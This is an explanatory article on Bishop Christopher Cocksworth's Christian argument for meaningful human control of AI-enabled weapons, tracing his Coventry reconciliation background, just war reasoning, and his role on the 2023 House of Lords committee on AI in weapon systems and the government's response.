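# Christopher Cocksworth on just war, human dignity and military artificial intelligence

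## Cocksworth, Coventry Cathedral and the just war tradition

Christopher Cocksworth (born 1959) is a Church of England bishop and theologian who has argued, on Christian grounds, that humans must keep control of weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). He holds a doctorate in theology, was principal of Ridley Hall, a Cambridge college that trains clergy, and became Bishop of Coventry in 2008. Twenty-six of the Church's diocesan bishops sit in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the British Parliament. Cocksworth was one of them from November 2012 to November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Coventry*. He spent most of his last year there on a select committee on AI in weapon systems. He has been Dean of Windsor, the head of St George's Chapel at Windsor Castle, since November 2023, and after taking up that post he wrote an essay on military AI,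 The Living Church's *AI — Not Made in the Image & Likeness of God*.

He had spoken about war many times before he joined the committee, usually as the bishop of Coventry, a bombed city. Coventry may have produced his view of AI weapons, but judging that requires knowing what the cathedral's ministry is and what he has said about it.

### The cathedral's ministry of reconciliation

On the night of 14 November 1940, around 500 German bombers spent more than ten hours attacking Coventry, a centre of munitions and metalworking in the English Midlands. The official death toll was 568, though the University of Warwick's *City of peace and reconciliation* says the true number could be much higher. The raid destroyed 4,300 homes and damaged about two-thirds of the city's buildings, according to the Religion Media Centre's *From the ruins of Coventry*. Fire gutted St Michael's, a fourteenth-century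 church that had become a cathedral only in 1918.

Dick Howard, the cathedral's provost (the priest in charge of it), had tried and failed to save the building that night. The next day he committed himself to seeking no revenge and to working for forgiveness and, eventually, reconciliation with the people responsible. Britain had four and a half more years of war with Germany ahead, and people at the time thought the idea very radical, according to Coventry Cathedral's *Our story of forgiveness*. In a BBC broadcast from the ruins on Christmas Day, Howard said that after the war Britons should work with their former enemies to build "a kinder, more Christ Child-like world".

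Howard also wrote "Father Forgive" on a charred wall and later had the words carved into the stone. They come from Christ's prayer on the cross, "Father, forgive them", and Howard deliberately left out "them". John Witcombe, a later dean of the cathedral, told PBS that when people asked Howard why, he answered, "We're all complicit in this." Without "them", the prayer does not separate the innocent from the guilty, and the people of Coventry confess alongside the men who bombed them. A preacher made the same point in Coventry Cathedral's *Jerusalem sermon* (2026), saying that Howard counted himself and his community among those who needed forgiving.

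In the same days a local priest, Arthur Wales, made the ministry's best-known emblem by wiring together three medieval carpenters' nails from the rubble to form a cross. Copies of this Cross of Nails went to churches and other bodies that took up the ministry's work elsewhere. In 1974 the recipients formed the Community of the Cross of Nails, which now has more than 200 member centres around the world. Many of these centres recite the Litany of Reconciliation, a short prayer that Canon Joseph Poole wrote in 1958 around Howard's two words. The cathedral prays it at midday on weekdays.

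The oldest ties are with German cities, including Kiel, Dresden and Berlin. British and American aircraft destroyed the old centre of Dresden in February 1945 and killed at least 20,000 people. Not long after the war, a group of young people from Coventry went to Dresden to help rebuild a hospital run by an order of deaconesses, and young people from Dresden later came to work on the cathedral ruins. The exchange continues. In 2025 the German president laid a wreath at the altar of rubble in the ruins, then went straight to a sculpture, given by Dresden's Frauenkirche Foundation, that commemorates the city's dead (Church Times, 2025).

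### Cocksworth in Dresden

Cocksworth inherited all this as Bishop of Coventry and embraced it. He first visited Dresden after his appointment, made friends there, recovered from pneumonia in one of its hospitals and began to learn German in his fifties. On 13 February 2015, the seventieth anniversary of the bombing, he preached in the Kreuzkirche, one of the churches damaged in the raid. The sermon, published by the Diocese of Coventry as *A Sermon by the Bishop of Coventry in the Kreuzkirche, Dresden* (2015), starts from "Father, forgive", which he called a prayer common to both cities. He told the congregation that his own country's suffering was "only half the story" and that the other half belonged to the people it had once called enemies. He described the destruction of Dresden by British bombers as a scar on the conscience of his land.

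He preached at Würzburg the following month for the anniversary of the city's destruction, and in Berlin in 2018. In October 2021 the German ambassador presented him with the Commander's Cross of the Order of Merit and thanked him for his work with Kiel, Dresden and the Community of the Cross of Nails, as The Dresden Trust's *Bishop Christopher of Coventry honoured by Germany’s Federal President* records.

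Cocksworth gave his fullest account of what the ministry means in an address in Bavaria that December, *The Message of Coventry in Europe Today* (Cocksworth, 2021). He described reconciliation as a process in which people first admit their own fault before God and then, on that basis, repair their relations with one another. His point most relevant to the ethics of war was that noble aims such as peace and unity come to nothing if the means are corrupt. Europeans, he said, have fought wars and built empires in the name of both. He said a Christian should view a good outcome with some scepticism and ask how people reached it and whom they left behind.

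### What he said in Parliament about war

Cocksworth was not a pacifist. In September 2014 the government recalled Parliament to debate air strikes in Iraq against ISIS, the jihadist group also known as Daesh. Cocksworth opened his speech with Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor who resisted Hitler. Bonhoeffer had said that if a madman comes down the street swinging an axe, it is a duty to stop him as well as to bandage the injured. Cocksworth agreed that ISIS had to be stopped and focused on how. He doubted that anyone could bomb an ideology out of existence, and wanted a smaller objective, "binding the madman's arms". He asked how, under the pressure of a long campaign, ministers would check that their cause and intention were still justifiable, their objectives limited, their means legal and proportionate, and non-combatants safe. These are the standard tests of a just war, though he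 did not use that term. He ended by speaking of the ruined cathedral and Howard's prayer, which he glossed as "not just forgive them but forgive us all". Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry on ISIS and UK Military Action in Iraq* (2014) contains the full speech.

Fourteen months later, however, he opposed extending the strikes into Syria. He told the Lords on 2 December 2015 that, coming from Coventry, he was "kept in daily remembrance of the costs of military action, especially to civilians". He argued that because those costs were virtually certain, the chances of success had to be especially high. In Syria, unlike in Iraq, the RAF would have no government or army on the ground to work closely with, and talks in Vienna on a transitional Syrian government had barely begun. Civilian deaths would give ISIS a propaganda victory, and however skilled the pilots, there was "no such thing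 as a perfectly surgical strike from the air". Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry speaks in Lords debate on action against ISIL* (2015) reproduces the speech, in which he concluded that the prospect of success fell short of the threshold.

In a debate in November 2017, Cocksworth turned to the aftermath of war. He introduced himself as "no expert at all in defence policy" and argued that a country that takes part in a conflict has a duty to stay for the long work of reconstruction. His example was Gwilym Williams, a building officer whom the Allies stationed in Kiel in 1945. Williams did everything he could for the ruined town, and when Kiel's mayor learned that he came from Coventry, he was so moved that he called on his city to reach out to Coventry. Coventry's Lord Mayor visited in 1947, and Cocksworth had just been to the seventieth anniversary. In the speech, which Church in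 Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry* (2017) reprints, he also made a practical case to ministers that rebuilding belongs in the defence budget because it restores stability and lowers the risk that violence returns. He had in mind the Iraqi city of Mosul, which government forces had retaken from ISIS that summer.

He went further in December 2018, in a debate on reconciliation led by the Archbishop of Canterbury, saying that the duty to rebuild follows from having taken part in a war, whether or not the war was justified. He also raised Britain's arms sales to Saudi Arabia, whose coalition was bombing Yemen. Since 2015 Britain had sold the Saudis an estimated £4.6 billion of arms and given Yemen more than £570 million in aid. Cocksworth set aside whether the Saudis were right to be at war and condemned how they were fighting. In the same speech, reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop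 of Coventry speaks on peacebuilding and reconciliation* (2018), he said that "the Coventry story" had shaped him and that reconciliation has to be at work even during a war. He ended with his son's wedding that June, in the cathedral ruins, to a German woman; the bride's grandfather and the groom's had fought on opposite sides.

### Nuclear weapons

Before 2023, Cocksworth wrote about nuclear weapons more than any other weapon. In October 2018 he sent a message to a conference in Coventry of Christian CND, the Christian wing of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which published it on its website (Christian CND, 2018). He told members what happened to the city in 1940 and urged them to press for a thorough Christian scrutiny of nuclear deterrence, a doctrine that he said had served to justify "the unjustifiable". In 2020 he helped to draft a letter from about thirty bishops supporting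 the UN Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and on 21 January 2021, the day before the treaty came into force, he pressed ministers in the Lords to engage with it. The Diocese of Coventry's *Bishop Christopher encourages support for groundbreaking nuclear treaty* (2021) reported both and invited local people to draw on the city's spirit of reconciliation in backing the campaign.

His most developed statement is a talk he gave in Coventry on 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Lord Mayor's Committee for Peace and Reconciliation organised the meeting, according to Coventry City of Peace's *Bishop of Coventry*. That same week he said he wanted Coventry to keep its twinning with the Russian city of Volgograd. The *Church Times* published a version of the talk in April. In *One bomb is one too many*, Cocksworth (2022) gave three practical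 objections to deterrence. He argued that it lets nuclear states bully neighbours without nuclear weapons, that a miscalculation will eventually defeat it, and that some governments now plan to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. He also made a moral objection, that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do, so keeping the bomb only as a deterrent is no excuse. He argued that nobody should hold the power to "unmake humanity", which makes a mockery of human dignity and of God.

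### Did Coventry shape his view of AI weapons?

Cocksworth has himself linked the cathedral's history to his judgement about nuclear weapons. "My experience in Coventry has informed and enriched my determination on this moral point," he wrote in the 2022 article. He explained that deterrence rests on a fixed resolve to retaliate, whereas Howard had refused to retaliate in 1940.

He has made no such link for AI in any of the speeches and articles above. In the AI essay he mentions Coventry once, to explain how he came to be in the Lords. He writes that he joined the committee with a moral position already formed and that its work reinforced it. He grounds that position in the belief that God made human beings in his own image, without reference to the ruins or "Father Forgive". Coventry also did not come up on 29 June 2023, when he asked witnesses about a set of draft international articles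 on autonomous weapons. Coventry's influence on his view of military AI is therefore an inference, which has some support but less than the biography suggests.

The 2015 speech is one piece of evidence that Coventry may have shaped Cocksworth's view of military AI. The city reminded him daily of what bombing does to civilians, and a man with that in mind might well distrust a machine that chooses its own targets. But Lord Harries, a former Bishop of Oxford with no comparable connection to Coventry, opposed the Syrian strikes in the same debate. The Anglican Communion News Service's *Bishops express concern at extension of UK's anti-Daesh airstrikes* (2015) reported that he went through the just war criteria one by one and found the first three met and the last three not. Cocksworth cited him in support. An Anglican bishop could therefore oppose the strikes on the basis of the shared just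 war tradition alone.

The nuclear article is weaker evidence than it looks. Its appeal to human dignity resembles the essay's, but Cocksworth credits Coventry mainly with the refusal to retaliate. Retaliation is not part of the usual case against autonomous weapons, which an army could use as easily to attack as to hit back. In another article, *Nuclear threat calls for leadership*, Cocksworth (2021) argued for the UN treaty from humanitarian need and contradictions in government policy, without mentioning the cathedral.

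The concern with what follows a war looks like a more promising link between Coventry and the AI essay. In 2017 Cocksworth drew a duty to rebuild from Coventry's friendship with Kiel, and near the end of the essay he asks whether new weapons will help or hinder a just peace after the fighting. These may well be the same idea, but in the essay he credits it to recent work in the just war tradition and to a forthcoming book by the theologian Nicole Kunkel.

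In *Redemption*, an essay in The Living Church about the eightieth anniversary of the Dresden raid, Cocksworth wrote that since he had moved to Windsor he should leave Coventry's stories to those still there. He may have done the same when he wrote about AI, so his silence about Coventry is not strong evidence against the link. Coventry probably focused his attention on civilians and the aftermath of war. There is little sign that it gave him his argument for human control, which rests on a doctrine he would have taught as a theologian anywhere.

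### The just war tradition and autonomous weapons

The just war tradition is a mainly Christian body of moral thought about when people may go to war and how they may fight. Like most writers on the subject, Cocksworth traces it to Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430. The tradition has three parts, usually known by their Latin names, and Cocksworth's speeches illustrate each of them.

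*Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war. Its usual tests are a just cause, a proper authority, a right intention, last resort, a reasonable prospect of success, and an expected good that outweighs the harm. Cocksworth was applying the test of success when he opposed strikes in Syria. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct during the war and binds both sides, including the side with the better cause. His complaint about the Saudi campaign in Yemen was about this kind of conduct. *Jus post bellum*, which writers have developed much more recently, concerns what justice requires after the fighting stops. It includes the duty to help rebuild Mosul.

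Two rules make up most of *jus in bello*, and both are also part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, and never civilians as such. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics who has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2007, gave Cocksworth's committee an example on 8 June 2023. A German gun system called MANTIS shoots down mortar shells in flight and, according to its manufacturer, can also locate the mortar. Sharkey said it would be indiscriminate for a weapon to use that information to fire straight back without anyone checking whether the mortar stood in the middle of a village (House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

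Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. Take an enemy ammunition lorry parked beside a block of flats. The lorry is a legitimate target, so an attack on it can satisfy discrimination. If it holds a few crates of rifle rounds and the blast would kill thirty residents, the attack is disproportionate. If it holds the rockets that the enemy means to fire at a city that night, a commander might reach a different answer about the same thirty people. The facts on the street are identical in the two cases. What differs is the value of the target, and that depends on the wider course of the war. (The word also turns up in *jus ad bellum*, where it refers to the harm and good of the war as a whole.)

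An autonomous weapon system (AWS) can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, explained to the committee how these weapons work, at the same session as Sharkey. A commander activates the weapon in an area. Its sensors scan for anything that matches a stored description, called the target profile, and the weapon applies force when they find a match. The commander chooses the area and the profile, but exactly where and when the weapon attacks depends on what the sensors detect. Some missile defences already work this way, and Moyes did not want to ban those. He worried more about weapons such as the Harop, a drone that can circle over a wide area for a long time looking for a target, because the longer and wider it searches, the less its user can predict what it will hit.

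A weapon can be autonomous in this sense without AI. In a later session of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), held on 29 June, the committee's chairman and the software engineer Laura Nolan agreed that an anti-personnel mine is an example. AI matters because it allows more complicated target profiles, which the people using the weapon may not fully understand.

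States still disagree about the exact definition. The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross use versions close to the one above. The British government had declined to adopt any, saying that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. The committee thought a durable definition was possible. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* records the committee's request for working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapon systems, since a weapon can be autonomous in only some of its critical functions.

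## The House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems, 2023

The House of Lords appointed the committee on 31 January 2023. Its remit was to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems, according to UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had suggested it. The chairman was Lord Lisvane, a peer with no party affiliation and a former Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official. The committee began taking evidence in March, heard from 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The group, which had made a submission itself, complained that the committee's members came entirely from the core of the political and military establishment.

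The complaint has some merit. Lord Browne had been Defence Secretary, Lord Hamilton had been a defence minister, and Lord Houghton had been the professional head of the armed forces. But Browne favoured a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while Houghton worried that too much regulation would deprive Britain of the advantage the technology offered. Cocksworth, the only bishop on the committee, was a member from its first day until 6 November. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December.

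### Who checks the ministry?

James Black of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 20 April 2023 that private companies now lead the development of military AI, whereas early computing and the jet engine had come out of government-funded laboratories. Cocksworth said that this put a "massive weight" of moral responsibility on the companies. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed with a Ministry of Defence policy statement that described companies as a useful moral check because they would refuse to work with a ministry whose conduct they disapproved of. Someone had also suggested to the committee a "digital Hippocratic oath" for engineers, and Cocksworth wondered how technologists' minds are formed.

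Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer working at Fujitsu, was the bluntest, saying that whoever wrote the policy statement should study the last few centuries of corporate capitalism, starting with the East India Company. He said companies take ethics seriously when their customers do, so the motive is still profit. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, agreed, and recalled that Google had set up an ethics board and soon shut it down. Black saw some evidence of a check in the objections of large technology companies' employees to Pentagon contracts, but thought that pressure from shareholders continued as before. Courtney Bowman argued that some companies do build moral responsibility into their work, though he had an interest in the answer because he was speaking for Palantir, which sells software to armed forces.

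Cocksworth had narrowed the question right after Dear's first answer, before Payne and Bowman spoke. He was asking only whether companies had "a part to play", not suggesting that the ministry should rely on them. Dear replied that they would have a huge part in deploying the technology once the ministry started to buy it, which is a different matter. Nobody addressed the oath. A company can turn down a contract, but a competitor can then accept it, and none of the four witnesses gave an example of a company's refusal changing what the ministry did.

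A week later, on 27 April, the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee. She belonged to a panel of outside experts and officials that had advised on the ministry's five ethical principles for its use of AI, published in June 2022: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Cocksworth asked her how much power the panel had and how seriously the ministry took it. He said written evidence had praised the principles as statements of intention, and asked whether she saw any sign of them being applied in policy and practice.

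Taddeo said that officials had shown the panel drafts and taken its comments seriously, including her own quite specific ones on matters such as wording. But the panel had not discussed autonomous weapons, and it had no say in how the principles were applied. She wanted a separate board for that, "with a stick", able to review or veto what the ministry did. Applying the principles was difficult, she said, because they are broad, like those of a constitution, and may conflict in a given case. Practitioners working alone might reduce each principle to a simple operational measure without weighing it against the others.

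### Automation bias and prior control

Cocksworth chaired the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's session on 25 May because Lisvane was away, and he asked the opening question. He admitted that he sometimes obeyed his satnav even when he suspected it was wrong. At other times he decided it was always wrong and ignored it, which he said was not helpful either. He asked whether a similar "bias to believe" was a serious concern in AI weapons, and what anyone could do about it.

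This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It matters for weapons because a rule that a human must approve every attack achieves little if the human approves whatever the machine proposes. Taddeo had told the committee in April that the risk is greatest when operators are under stress, have had poor training, and have no assurance from their organisation that they may disagree with the machine.

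Gopal Ramchurn, professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, described how the habit forms. A drone pilot gets tired during long periods of low-risk flying, lets the machine make the decisions, and is not ready when a high-risk situation suddenly arises. Ramchurn added that machines may also influence people without their noticing, as shopping and film websites do when they shape customers' tastes. Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, thought designers could reduce the problem. If a machine signals when it is uncertain, or when it encounters something absent from its training data, its operator gradually learns when to trust it and when to step in. He called this "calibrated trust". It would help with both of Cocksworth's habits, since a driver who knows where a satnav goes wrong has no reason to obey it blindly or to ignore it.

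Speed is a separate difficulty, because even an alert and sceptical operator needs time to think. Ramchurn said it was irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that decide in less than a second. He did not say whether this meant that armies should not use such machines or that they should stop pretending that a person supervises each decision.

Cocksworth asked van Diggelen how people could keep any meaningful control at that speed. Van Diggelen proposed exercising control earlier, when people are not in a hurry, which he called prior control. Before the mission, a person thinks through the events that might occur and specifies what the machine must do in each case, in a kind of contract. The machine then operates alone and follows the relevant instruction if one of those events happens. He said human teams do this all the time. For it to work, the person giving the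 instructions has to anticipate how the situation may develop and know how the machine will behave in it.

The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, is a simple case. The missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to judge each one. But people have decided in advance what the gun may treat as a target, and the commanding officer decides when the threat justifies switching it on.

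Browne doubted that the method would extend to AI. Witnesses had regularly told the committee that these systems can behave differently in circumstances that look identical to a human, and he did not see how anyone could write reliable instructions for them. Van Diggelen replied that users should not deploy a system whose behaviour is very unpredictable to them. He also conceded that an enemy will deliberately act in ways the system has not been trained for. He proposed that the machine should recognise a new situation and involve a human. But Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow, had warned that when events are rare it can be very hard to tell a faulty reading from something truly unusual, and Ramchurn said that a system may not correctly recognise the situation it is in. Even if the machine does involve a human, the operator may have only a fraction of a second to respond, which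 is the problem that prior control was meant to solve.

Prior control therefore seems sound for a ship at sea, where few things resemble an incoming missile, but much weaker in a city. After Baroness Hodgson objected that machines have no empathy, Van Diggelen said that a machine should never make a moral decision. He defined this as a decision that no human has planned in advance, that affects human values and that may have legal consequences. The definition is useful, but a commander still has to work out beforehand which decisions will be moral ones.

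Later in the session Cocksworth asked whether existing law was sufficient. Ramchurn doubted that states would agree on new rules or manage to police them. Van Diggelen was more hopeful and cited the European Union's AI Act, although he had earlier said that, while chemical weapons leave traces, it would be very difficult to prove that an enemy had run a weapon in a fully autonomous mode.

### Questions to ministers

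On 7 September the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement; Paul Lincoln, a senior official; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes. Cocksworth began by saying that the witnesses had reinforced a reassuring theme of the inquiry, that AI is a good servant and that nobody wants it as a master. He then asked how the ministry trained people to work with autonomous weapons, particularly those that keep learning after deployment.

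Cartlidge offered Phalanx as an example of what the ministry calls "context-appropriate human involvement". Cocksworth answered that the relation between human and machine looked fairly straightforward there, but that adding AI seemed to make it exponentially more complex. Lincoln said that a weapon that taught itself to do something substantially different would have to go back through an Article 36 review. States carry out these reviews under a treaty article of that number to check whether international law prohibits a new weapon.

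Cocksworth asked how long such a review takes. He called this an ignorant question, but none of the three could answer it. Cartlidge later passed on a note from his officials saying that the ministry probably had no record of average times, that an urgent review could be very quick, and that a complex weapon could take far longer. Copinger-Symes said that the ministry was looking at ways to assess a learning weapon in the field and was "probably not there yet". This gap mattered because a review protects nobody if the weapon changes its behaviour faster than lawyers can examine it.

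He also returned to the subject he had raised with Taddeo, asking how the ministry put its ethical principles into practice and whether it needed help doing so. Cartlidge talked about the Ukrainian civilians he had watched training on Salisbury Plain and the ethical duty to help them defend themselves. Cocksworth tried again, saying his question was less about the high-level principles than their application. Lincoln then described instructions, still in preparation, that would require developers to build the principles into their systems and analyse the hazards, with a verification process. Cocksworth suggested that the ethics panel might examine whether the whole approach was coherent, and Lincoln said he was sure they could reflect on that.

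Committee members ask questions to get answers on the record, so their questions are poor evidence of what they believe. That applies especially to 25 May, when Cocksworth stood in for the chairman and took up a subject the committee had discussed from the start. The subjects he returned to unprompted are better evidence. Once in April and twice in September he asked how ethical principles reach the people who build and use weapons, and he consistently asked more about engineers, operators and advisers than about the machines. His remark about servant and master is the closest he came to stating a view, but he presented it as a theme of the hearings. He gave no theological reason for human control in any of these four sessions.

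### The committee's recommendations and the government's reply

The committee accepted that AI could make weapons faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties, and it did not ask the government to give up autonomous weapons. Its central recommendation on control was that the government must ensure human control "at all stages of a system's lifecycle, from design to deployment", and above all in selecting and attacking targets. (Cocksworth's later essay misprints "lifecycle" as "lifestyle".) The committee also held that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and asked for meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys, so that a person is clearly answerable for what the weapon does.

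Ministers replied in February 2024. The UK government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) reprints all 36 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations with the ministers' answers. Ministers said they agreed on human control, but described it as meaningful control exercised "through context-appropriate human involvement" over the system's whole lifecycle. They said this involvement includes every point at which a qualified person influences, directs or limits what the system does. It therefore includes testing a weapon and setting its parameters before a mission.

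This is close to van Diggelen's prior control, and it does not require anyone to make a decision at the moment of attack. In September, Lord Fairfax had asked whether the rule would be satisfied if a person released a swarm of defensive drones that then chose how to engage an enemy swarm without human input. Cartlidge thought it arguably would, provided the designers had set tight limits and the drones were not fully autonomous. Fairfax replied that his drones were fully autonomous once released, and Lincoln referred him back to the lifecycle and the design. In April, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International had objected to the word "involvement" for much this reason, and wanted "control" instead. The ministers did accept that the setting matters, and wrote that a fast air-defence system or a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than a complex urban area.

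To counter automation bias, the committee recommended training operators to understand a weapon and its limits well enough to have the "confidence and capacity" to override it. The government agreed, but added that operators would not need an engineer's knowledge. It said it was exploring a distinct military trade for operators of AI, possibly with licences and regular recertification. Such training addresses Cocksworth's satnav problem but not Ramchurn's, because however confident they are, people cannot override a decision that is over in half a second.

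The committee also asked ministers to show Parliament an effective system of Article 36 reviews for weapons that keep learning, with thresholds that would trigger a new review. The ministers replied that a new review would be appropriate after "material changes" to a weapon, but did not define "material". Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute had told the committee in April that American policy had the same weakness, because it required a new review after a "substantial" change without defining the word.

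The committee was more critical on ethics. The government had claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". It asked the ministry to publish the ethics panel's membership, agendas and minutes, and to widen the panel's work to cover autonomous weapons and the use of the principles in armed conflict. The second request resembles what Cocksworth had suggested to Lincoln, but Browne and Taddeo had also pressed for stronger oversight, and there is no evidence of whose idea prevailed. Ministers conceded that they had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of the panel's six meetings. They said that the panel's terms of reference already covered the wider work, and they did not offer the veto that Taddeo wanted.

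Ministers refused to adopt the committee's definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons because they feared that campaigners and other states would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. Such a ban might cover weapons that could act autonomously even if their users prevented them from doing so. Ministers also rejected the committee's call for a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, arguing that humanitarian law already prohibits the conduct that worried the committee. The committee had also asked Britain to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command and control systems. Ministers promised only that human political control would remain, however AI was used in those systems.

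### British policy and the international talks

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, according to Hansard (2024), and the minister, Lord Minto, held to this position. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that the agreement the committee wanted would be "a gift to our adversaries". He added that Britain had no intention of creating fully autonomous weapons and would always keep context-appropriate human involvement. He spoke for Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which lost office that July. His speech shows the policy the Labour government inherited, but British policy may have changed by late 2026.

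No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed one mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, and Coyle told the committee that Russia had used this rule to block progress. In late 2023 the members, including Britain, gave their expert group until 2025 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Browne told ministers in September 2023 that more than 90 countries wanted binding rules and that the UN Secretary-General had called for states to conclude them by 2026.

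## Human dignity and the argument for human judgement

Cocksworth gave his theological reasons for human control in an undated essay in Covenant, the online journal of The Living Church. The essay quotes the committee's report of 1 December 2023 and says that a study by the German theologian Nicole Kunkel will appear "next year". Her book, *An Ethical Evaluation of Lethal Functions in Autoregulative Weapons Systems* (Kunkel, 2024), came out on 30 December 2024, so he probably wrote the essay between those dates. If "next year" meant 2024, he wrote it in December 2023. But the book came out so late in 2024 that the publisher may have planned it for 2025, in which case he could have written the essay at any time in 2024.

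The essay is short and does not set out its argument formally. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. God made human beings in his own image and likeness, which gives them a distinctive dignity.
2. Because they bear that image, they can reason and judge particular cases. Human judgement sees a situation whole, is free to depart from its instructions, and has room for empathy and mercy.
3. Machines compute. They analyse data with algorithms, and this is not intelligence in the human sense.
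4. People who credit machines with human powers deceive themselves. Theologically they are one step from idolatry, and in practice they may trust a weapon with life-and-death judgements that it is not competent to make.
5. God calls those who bear his image to act responsibly, which means making judgements that stand up to moral scrutiny and expecting to answer for them.
6. Nobody may pass that calling to something that is not human. To do so denies one's humanity and ends up deforming it.
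7. People must therefore keep meaningful human control of weapons.

Cocksworth's argument is missing a premise just before its conclusion. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon need not think that he has passed his responsibility to it. He can say that he chose the weapon and the area and will answer for whatever it does. Lord Houghton, the former head of the armed forces, made a similar point to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 27 April 2023. He said that when a ship's defences find and fire on a target by themselves, legal responsibility still lies with the person who delegated authority to them. To get from responsibility to control, Cocksworth needs to add that people cannot properly answer for what they do not control. He never says this outright in the essay, though Mariarosaria Taddeo had argued for it at the same session.

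### Genesis, Smith and Kunkel

In Genesis 1:26 God decides to make human beings in his image and likeness and to give them dominion over the other animals. The verse does not define this likeness. Some theologians have identified it with human abilities, above all reason, and others with the task of governing the world on God's behalf or with people's relationship with God. Cocksworth uses the first two ideas, treating reason as a gift and responsibility as a calling.

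Cocksworth holds that people can reason because God made them in his image. If bearing that image simply meant being able to reason, a machine that reasoned well enough would have a claim to it, and a person with severe brain damage might lose it. His wording avoids both implications. On his view, a machine could match human reasoning and still not bear the image, although he does not discuss the case.

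Cocksworth explains the difference between people and machines using the distinction between reckoning and judgement in the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's 2019 book on AI. He takes the distinction from Kunkel's summary of it in an earlier article on her doctoral research. *Autoregulative Waffensysteme* (Kunkel, 2021) explains reckoning as the way a machine calculates its picture of the world by algorithm. Judgement takes in the material and social world that a person lives in and has to navigate.

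Kunkel's example is the Harpy, an Israeli missile that circles over enemy territory until it detects a particular radio signal, usually from an air-defence system, then dives on the source. It cannot readily distinguish a signal from a military site from one coming from a house or a hospital. In Smith's terms, matching the signal is reckoning, while working out what the building is and whether anyone should attack it takes judgement.

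Cocksworth borrows the distinction but changes it slightly. He writes that human beings are "enabled by God" to judge, whereas Kunkel's summary of Smith does not mention God. Kunkel also wrote that machines cannot *at present* set sensible goals for complex operations, and Cocksworth's essay omits the qualification "at present".

Kunkel proposes that we stop calling these weapons autonomous. For Kant, autonomy meant the ability to give oneself moral laws, which no machine has. Writers usually say that they mean something weaker, but Kunkel doubts that this disclaimer works. She argues that people either keep the old meaning in mind and give machines decisions that machines cannot sensibly make, or apply the weaker meaning to human beings and start to think of themselves as machines. She prefers "autoregulative", a term from cybernetics, the study of self-governing systems. A thermostat regulates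 itself, but somebody else decided that it should control the temperature. Cocksworth keeps the usual term but prefixes it with "so-called". Like Kunkel, he puts the "intelligence" of machines in quotation marks.

He also quotes the phrase "to do otherwise" when describing human freedom, without giving a source. Taddeo had used those words at the April hearing about an operator's freedom to reject a machine's advice. But Kunkel reports an argument closer to Cocksworth's by the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who pointed out that a soldier with a legitimate target in his sights can still decide, out of pity, not to fire, whereas a machine will attack whatever it has been set to attack.

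According to her list of publications, *Veröffentlichungen* (2025), Kunkel's book grew out of her 2023 Berlin doctorate and won a Bonhoeffer research prize in 2025. In it she argues that these weapons will very probably increase the risk to people who take no part in the fighting, and that nobody can operate a human-machine system responsibly unless a human is in control. She then turns to Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who held that acting responsibly may require taking on guilt. Someone who uses a machine to avoid that guilt may become guilty by doing so. In the title of a 2025 article, she calls such weapons "cheap grace", Bonhoeffer's phrase for forgiveness that requires nothing of the sinner.

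This supports Cocksworth's claim that people may not pass their calling on. He was familiar enough with Bonhoeffer to open his 2014 speech on Iraq with him. But Kunkel's conclusion is less absolute than Cocksworth's tone suggests. In the 2021 article, she allowed that people might be able to use an autoregulative weapon safely in simple settings, such as the deep sea or a clearly bounded airspace. She could also imagine a system that took over to a very limited extent if its human operators were completely out of action.

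### Who answers for a lethal decision

Cocksworth says that law, ethics and theology all need to settle who is responsible for a lethal decision. He says least about law, though the legal point is fairly simple, since a court can try a commander but not a missile. Under humanitarian law, commanders must also know enough about how and why a weapon works to be morally and legally responsible for using it, according to *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024).

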